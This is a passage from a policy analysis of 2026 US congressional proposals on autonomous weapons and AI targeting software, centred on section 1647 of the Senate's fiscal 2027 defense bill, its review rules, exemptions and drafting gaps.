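Read literally, Schiff's wording would require senior review of the armed drone even though a person chooses every tank it attacks, which is about as much human control as anyone in this debate has asked for. Schiff exempts semi-autonomous weapons from that review only if they have no capability to function as autonomous ones, and on that reading the drone has this capability because it identifies tanks. If it uses AI to identify them, it would need both reviews. The exemption for identification systems would not apply, because it covers only systems whose "sole purpose and outcome" is identification, and the drone also fires.

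Schiff probably did not intend this. His bill separately defines semi-autonomous weapons as including those that identify and track targets, and a lawyer could argue that the broad reading leaves that category almost empty. Changing "or" to "and" would remove the ambiguity. The exception for urgent defense against incoming rockets and missiles needs a similar fix. It lists "unmanned aircraft systems" as a separate exempt category, which exempts drones themselves, though Schiff presumably meant to exempt defenses against them.

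Despite its narrower definition, Gillibrand's bill does more than Schiff's to regulate the targeting software in the last row. It classes AI that recommends targets for lethal operations as "high-consequence." AI in this class requires written approval from a senior official and, normally, notice to the armed services committees 15 days before a new category goes into use. Schiff's design and review rules apply only to weapons.

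Targeting software can contribute to a disaster even if people approve every strike. Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand sought an investigation into a suspected US strike on an Iranian girls' school, including whether AI had helped select the school as a target (Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, *Gillibrand Introduces Groundbreaking New Bill*, 2026). The technology scholar Kevin Baker blamed old information in the Pentagon's Maven targeting system (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, 2026). He said people had failed to update a database, and others had built a system fast enough to make that failure lethal. If Baker is right, requiring another person to approve the strike would have done little good unless that person could check the target independently.

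A House bill from July would require such a check, making commanders verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source for the first five years, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). Its sponsors are Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Tom Barrett. For lethal force, though, the bill accepts "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop." Here too the "or" matters, because oversight alone would be enough.

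### What Republican members have said

Ernst's remarks in May addressed the directive itself. Roger Wicker of Mississippi, who chairs the full committee, spoke more generally in June, after the committee had approved its defense bill. In a statement quoted by The Washington Times (2026), he said the bill took "thoughtful approaches on artificial intelligence, autonomous weapons, low-cost munitions, and cyber operations." The quoted statement supports the bill as a package but does not show whether Wicker thinks a person should approve each attack, or how he regards any of the four Democrats' bills.

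Tom Cotton of Arkansas co-sponsored a separate bill with Kelly on maintaining troops' skills as they rely more on AI. In Kelly's press release, Cotton said that military advantage would depend on "leveraging AI as much as possible" and on whether forces could "adapt and execute when AI systems fail." He was concerned with training and took no position there on autonomous weapons.

Slotkin, a Democrat, told NOTUS before the markup that she expected the committee's starting draft to include her proposal, and that this would mean "there's [bipartisan] agreement." She was inferring her Republican colleagues' views, and they can accept a provision as part of a large bill without endorsing the argument for it.

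### Adversaries, speed and jamming

Senators in both parties have worried about falling behind rivals. At Selva's hearing in 2017, Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, complained that new military technology could take decades to reach the field while competitors improved. Slotkin's bill opens with a call for the armed forces to "aggressively adopt" AI, and her press release refers to winning an AI race against China. Gillibrand says that she does not want to "stifle technological progress." Kelly's office instead argues that China and Russia are working to disrupt American AI, so a weapon that depends on it may fail in the war the Pentagon bought it for.

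The need for speed is a strong argument for autonomous missile defense, and the senators largely accept it in their bills. Gillibrand and Schiff make exceptions for interception, and Kelly's bill specifies that it does not prohibit interceptors designed to keep human supervision. Slotkin makes no separate exception, but her standard could allow a supervised gun.

An attack drone that loses contact with its operator is the harder case. Suppose an enemy jams the Army's loitering munition, described earlier, before it has found a radar. Gillibrand's proposal would have prevented the Army from fielding the munition without a vote of Congress. Schiff's rule on lost communications would forbid it to choose a radar that no one had selected. Kelly's proposal would let it continue if the test director had certified the design. Under Slotkin's bill, whether it could continue would depend on what "supervision"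 means, unless the secretary had issued a waiver.

Schiff's rule gives an enemy a reason to jam, because jamming would stop the attack. The deterrence argument for autonomy is strongest here, since an enemy has less to fear from American drones if it expects them to abort when they lose their radio link. But jamming also stops an operator from correcting a mistake, and an enemy might try to spoof the drone's sensors at the same time. Kelly's approach, which requires tests against jamming and spoofing before fielding, seems the best of the four for this case. It would work only if the test director had enough staff to do the testing and Congress removed the language that lets a weapon's design excuse the absence of human control.

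## The committee's fiscal 2027 bill: putting the policy into law

NSPM-11, which President Trump signed on June 5, 2026, also required the Pentagon to review Directive 3000.09 every year. The first update was due September 3, but three months later no revised directive appears to be public.

The administration's main concern was speed. Weaver (2026), in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*, reported that the president was directing the military and national security agencies to adopt AI faster. The Pentagon could revise the directive without a vote in Congress, and a revision meant to speed adoption could shorten the senior review or exempt more weapons from it. On June 10, five days after Trump signed the memorandum, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defense bill that would put much of the directive's policy into law.

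### Who wrote the text

The committee approved S. 4784, its draft of the fiscal 2027 NDAA, by 18 votes to 9. The main rules on autonomous weapons are in section 1647, which would add a permanent section to title 10 of the federal code. Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) reproduces the text.

The bill's language on autonomous weapons largely tracks a bill introduced on June 8 by Jack Reed of Rhode Island, the committee's senior Democrat, and Chris Coons of Delaware, the senior Democrat on the defense appropriations subcommittee, according to Liang. The Republican majority accepted the Reed-Coons text into the committee's starting draft. Liang says the committee's language also takes substantial portions from Mark Kelly's bill. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer credit a Kelly amendment with the provision on "ultimate human responsibility."

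Both accounts fit the text. That phrase appears in the title of Kelly's June 4 bill, which also contained the incident database and the protection for operators who report unreliable weapons. Section 1653, a separate provision on human oversight of the use of force, may also come from a Kelly amendment.

Kelly voted against the bill as a whole. S. 4784 also covers military pay, shipbuilding and troop levels in Europe, so his vote is poor evidence that he no longer supported his own language in the bill.

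### What "ultimate human responsibility" means

Kelly's provision, Section 1647, does not require a person to approve each attack, although O'Shaughnessy and Oyer's description of it as ensuring that "humans retain authority over lethal use of force" could easily suggest that it does. The section defines ultimate human responsibility as a commander's or operator's ability to understand the weapon's operational context, to supervise and stop it "when appropriate given system design," and to ensure that its use is legal. A commander who launches a drone and lets it choose its target could meet all three conditions.

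The section defines a "decision to engage" as a determination by a human official with authority to release weapons. But it uses the term only to identify which targeting software it covers, and does not require such a decision before each shot.

The bill requires weapons to have several features only "to the maximum extent practicable," although Liang writes that they "must" have them. These features include human supervision, a way to terminate an attack, fail-safes for manual control and records of target selection. The first three are also subject to Kelly's exception for system design. The practicability qualifier even applies to a clause telling the Pentagon to make sure that weapons operate legally, although the law of war has no such qualifier.

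Other parts of section 1647 are stricter. Personnel must "consistently monitor" deployed AI-enabled autonomous weapons, which the directive does not require. Operators must also keep a way to deactivate a weapon that behaves in unintended or illegal ways. Neither duty has an exception for system design. The bill does not specify how these duties fit with the looser list, so the Pentagon would probably choose the reading it preferred.

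The bill does not settle what "appropriate levels of human judgment" means. It creates two levels, but they classify weapons by the danger they pose if they fail. Level 1 weapons pose little or no risk to human life, and Level 2 weapons pose moderate to high risk. The level determines only whether the full list of testing requirements applies, and the bill never specifies what a person must do differently for a Level 2 weapon. Since section 1647 covers only lethal weapons, nearly all of them would be Level 2.

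### One reviewer instead of three

Liang writes that the bill would codify the directive's review process. The bill keeps the two stages and many of the same questions but changes who has to be satisfied with the answers.

| | Directive 3000.09 (2023) | S. 4784, section 1647 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Three senior officials at each stage | The under secretary for research and engineering, or someone the defense secretary designates, after consulting the vice chairman |
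| First review | Before formal development | Before prototyping or formal development |
| Length of approval | No expiry date | Three years |
| Waiver | By the deputy secretary, for urgent military need | None, but a clause protects rapid deployment in a crisis or war |
| Exempt weapons | Skip the senior review | Skip the review and also the section's design and testing rules |
| Targeting software | Not covered | Covered if it supports lethal engagements |
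| Nuclear launch | No rule | AI may not be used for the decision |

Neither the under secretary for policy, whose staff led the 2023 rewrite of the directive, nor the under secretary for acquisition would have a vote under the bill. The under secretary for research, whose job is to get new technology into the military, could approve a weapon without the agreement of any official with a different job. The Pentagon could keep the three-person panel as internal policy, but the bill refers to the directive's review as a "predecessor" process, which suggests that the committee expects the new process to replace it.

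Other changes would make the review stricter. It would cover prototypes, which can currently go ahead without senior approval. Reviewers would have to verify that a weapon can work under different degrees of human oversight without a redesign. Approvals would lapse after three years, so the Pentagon would have to review weapons already in service again.

The bill would broaden the exemptions in one respect. Supervised defenses against sudden or massed attack would be exempt even if they do not protect crewed platforms or occupied installations, as long as they engage equipment rather than people. The space-based defense against Chinese hypersonic missiles that Emil Michael described to senators in May might qualify.

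### What happens to waivers

Section 1647 contains no waiver clause, and the deputy secretary cannot use a directive to set aside a statute. As written, the section therefore ends the practice of skipping the review for urgent military need.

However, the section provides that nothing in it prevents the "rapid development and deployment" of military AI in "a national security crisis," a military conflict or a war. The bill does not define a crisis, specify who declares one, or limit the exception to weapons needed for the conflict in question. The Iran war might already have triggered the exception when the committee voted. Six days earlier, the House Armed Services Committee had approved its own defense bill after charged debates about the war, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026).

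This could leave Congress with less information than it gets now, when each waiver triggers a notice. If the Pentagon replaced the old review with the statutory one and relied on the crisis clause, it would issue no waiver and could argue that it owed no notice. The bill requires an annual report on the section until 2037 but does not specify the report's contents. Adding the crisis clause to the list of notice triggers would take one sentence.

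### The radar-hunting drone again

Under the directive, the Army's radar-hunting munition from the earlier examples counts as autonomous. Section 1647 uses the same definition but adds an exclusion: a weapon is not autonomous solely because its terminal guidance acquires and tracks "a target class designated by a human operator" before or at launch. Air-defense radars are a target class, so if the Army's lawyers could persuade the Pentagon that the exclusion applied, the bill's review and testing rules would not cover the munition or many of the weapons that prompted the bill. The rules might also not cover the swarm in Tan's example, which hunts for scattered tanks one by one.

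There are good arguments against that reading. Terminal guidance usually means the last part of a weapon's flight, and this drone spends up to forty minutes searching. The bill also exempts terminal guidance toward a target that an operator designated individually, provided the weapon does not discriminate among possible targets. That exemption would be almost pointless if naming a class were enough. The committee probably wanted to exclude ordinary homing missiles, and replacing "target class" with "individual target" would do that. As written, the exclusion is the most serious flaw in section 1647, because the rest of the section depends on which weapons are covered.

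If the drone is covered after all, the fail-safe rule would call for manual control when an enemy jams it, but an operator cannot take manual control over a jammed radio link. The Army would argue that the design makes the fail-safe inappropriate. The rule on records has a similar problem because the drone destroys itself when it attacks. Investigators would have little to review unless the drone transmitted its targeting data first, which jamming could prevent.

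### Nuclear weapons and domestic surveillance

The bill bars the Pentagon from using autonomy or AI "for the decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon." Liang traces the idea to a bipartisan effort in 2023 by Senator Ed Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu, Don Beyer and Ken Buck. The ban does not cover choosing nuclear targets, which Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would also have prohibited. It is unclear whether the ban covers software used to warn the president that an attack is under way. Such software doesn't make the launch decision, but a president with a few minutes to act might have little else to base it on.

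A second ban covers using AI to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States. It applies only to surveillance that the Constitution does not otherwise permit, and it exempts activities conducted in accordance with law. It therefore mostly prohibits what is already illegal. Liang calls the text less specific on domestic surveillance than the other Democratic proposals.

The ban may not do even that much, because another clause limits section 1647's requirements to lethal autonomous weapons and AI used in lethal targeting. Software that tracks protesters in Ohio falls into neither category. A lawyer could argue that the clause doesn't limit the ban because a prohibition is different from a requirement, but the committee could avoid the dispute by exempting the bans from the clause.

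A third ban covers lethal force by autonomous weapons "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment." It resembles Elissa Slotkin's proposal, but hers also required supervision and let the defense secretary waive it.

### Testing, incidents and civilians

The bill would make the director of operational test and evaluation responsible for ensuring that covered weapons and targeting software work in realistic conditions "against adaptive adversaries." This duty would apply however the Pentagon buys the system, even if the director's office would not normally oversee its testing. Testers would have to look for unexpected behavior, confirm that engineers can quickly retrain the software, and test again when the weapon gains a substantially new mode of operation.

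That is a lot of new work for an office whose budget the administration wants to cut by two-thirds. Kelly's bill gave the director a veto over fielding unsupervised weapons, but Section 1647 only requires the director to "ensure" that weapons function as expected. It does not require the Pentagon to wait for a certificate before fielding them. If the cut goes through, a backlog of untested systems will probably build up, along with heavy pressure to field them anyway.

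The incident repository is a clearer improvement. The Pentagon would have to collect reports of malfunctions, near misses and cases in which a system selected a target contrary to the commander's intent, even if nobody fired. Congress would not automatically see these reports. The bill would require the Pentagon to copy aviation's model as far as practicable, because flying became safer partly through pilots reporting close calls.

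Wilbanks and Chappell (2026) argue in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* that the measures before Congress leave "important gaps" in protecting civilians. The repository has such a gap. A targeting system might recommend a building that used to be a barracks and is now a school, and a commander might approve the strike. The software would have worked as designed, and the strike would have hit the intended building. None of the repository's listed categories clearly covers this, though the secretary could add it under a heading for other safety-related events. The suspected US strike on the Iranian girls' school may have been such a case.

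The bill covers targeting software, which the directive leaves out. It applies the review and testing rules to AI that helps validate a target, supports the decision to attack or calculates how to carry out the attack. But it also exempts autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems," which describes most software at a headquarters. The committee presumably did not mean to exempt the targeting software it covers in another subsection, but a program office could cite the exemption to avoid review.

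The bill lacks the expiry date that Basumallik and colleagues suggested as a guard against rigid rules. Under its own terms it is "temporary in nature" until the technology matures, but it would stay in force until Congress repealed it. Most of its requirements are so heavily qualified that rigidity is not the main danger. The exception is the review before prototyping, which could slow cheap experiments that put nobody at risk. Limiting that review to prototypes that fire live weapons would help avoid such delays.

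The Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* calls for "robust guardrails" in this year's defense act. Section 1647 would be the first statute to put general limits on how autonomous weapons work, but the crisis clause and the exclusion for target classes keep those limits from being robust.

### A bill that also promotes autonomy

Section 1647 opens by making it Pentagon policy to "maximize uses of autonomy and artificial intelligence capabilities to the extent practicable," while providing appropriate human oversight. The directive governs how the military may use autonomous weapons but does not require it to use as many as it can. Under the bill, a program manager who chose a remotely operated drone over an autonomous one might have to explain why.

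Section 917 provides for a new United States Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command. Liang reports that its responsibilities would include training, doctrine and the operational use of such systems.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later announced a command of his own, the Autonomous Warfare Command, on September 30. *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that it is supposed to fix an acquisition system that has fallen behind the technology. A month later, *U.S. military forges ahead on autonomous weaponry* (Price, 2026) contrasted Hegseth's push for drones and AI with the safeguards that Congress was considering.

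The defense bill links the two efforts. Hegseth needs Congress to authorize a new unified combatant command by statute, according to Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The November 30 memo that Vincent obtained calls for the command to begin initial operations by October 1, 2027. It directs officials to confer with Congress about the command's powers by December 31 and to send the president a nominee for commander by January 7.

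That gives the armed services committees some leverage. They could offer Hegseth his command in exchange for firmer rules on what it may field. But the memo also says that if Congress does not act, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary." Hegseth could probably assemble much of the organization that way, without the full legal status of a combatant command, and the committees would then have less leverage.

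### The House version and the bill's progress

The House bill, H.R. 8800, would instead have the Pentagon revise Directive 3000.09 within a year and extend it to mission planning. The extension would address Tan's complaint about AI that proposes courses of action. The bill would leave the Pentagon to decide what the new rules say, how the review works and whether waivers continue. Since NSPM-11 had already ordered a faster revision, the House bill would mainly add the coverage of mission planning.

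The House approach is easier to update, but a future deputy secretary could undo it more easily than the Senate's. Congress could combine the two by putting the review, the nuclear ban and the incident repository into statute and leaving the technical details to a revised directive. That would be better than enacting either version unchanged, given the drafting problems in section 1647.

The House passed its bill in July by 216 votes to 212. LegiScan's *US SB4784* (2026) records that a July 14 Senate motion to end debate on whether to take up the committee's bill failed, with 50 votes in favor and 46 against, because it needed 60. The majority leader, John Thune, preserved the option of another vote, and senators made further motions through July 27 to take up the bill.

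As of December 5, no record of Senate passage or a compromise text appears to be public. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources*, which collects documents on H.R. 8800, lists no compromise text. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a summary of the separate bill that would fund the department, still cites the Senate bill, S. 4784, for this year's military pay raise, however.

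A late agreement would not be unusual, since Trump signed last year's act on December 18. The leaders of the two armed services committees can negotiate a text privately and bring it to both chambers for a quick vote. They have many other issues to settle, including a measure on joint weapons production with Israel, described in *House-passed defense bill includes controversial US-Israel tech measure* (Ioanes, 2026). In a negotiation that large, they could drop or fix section 1647 with little public debate. If no defense act has passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, both bills will expire and the next Congress will have to start again.
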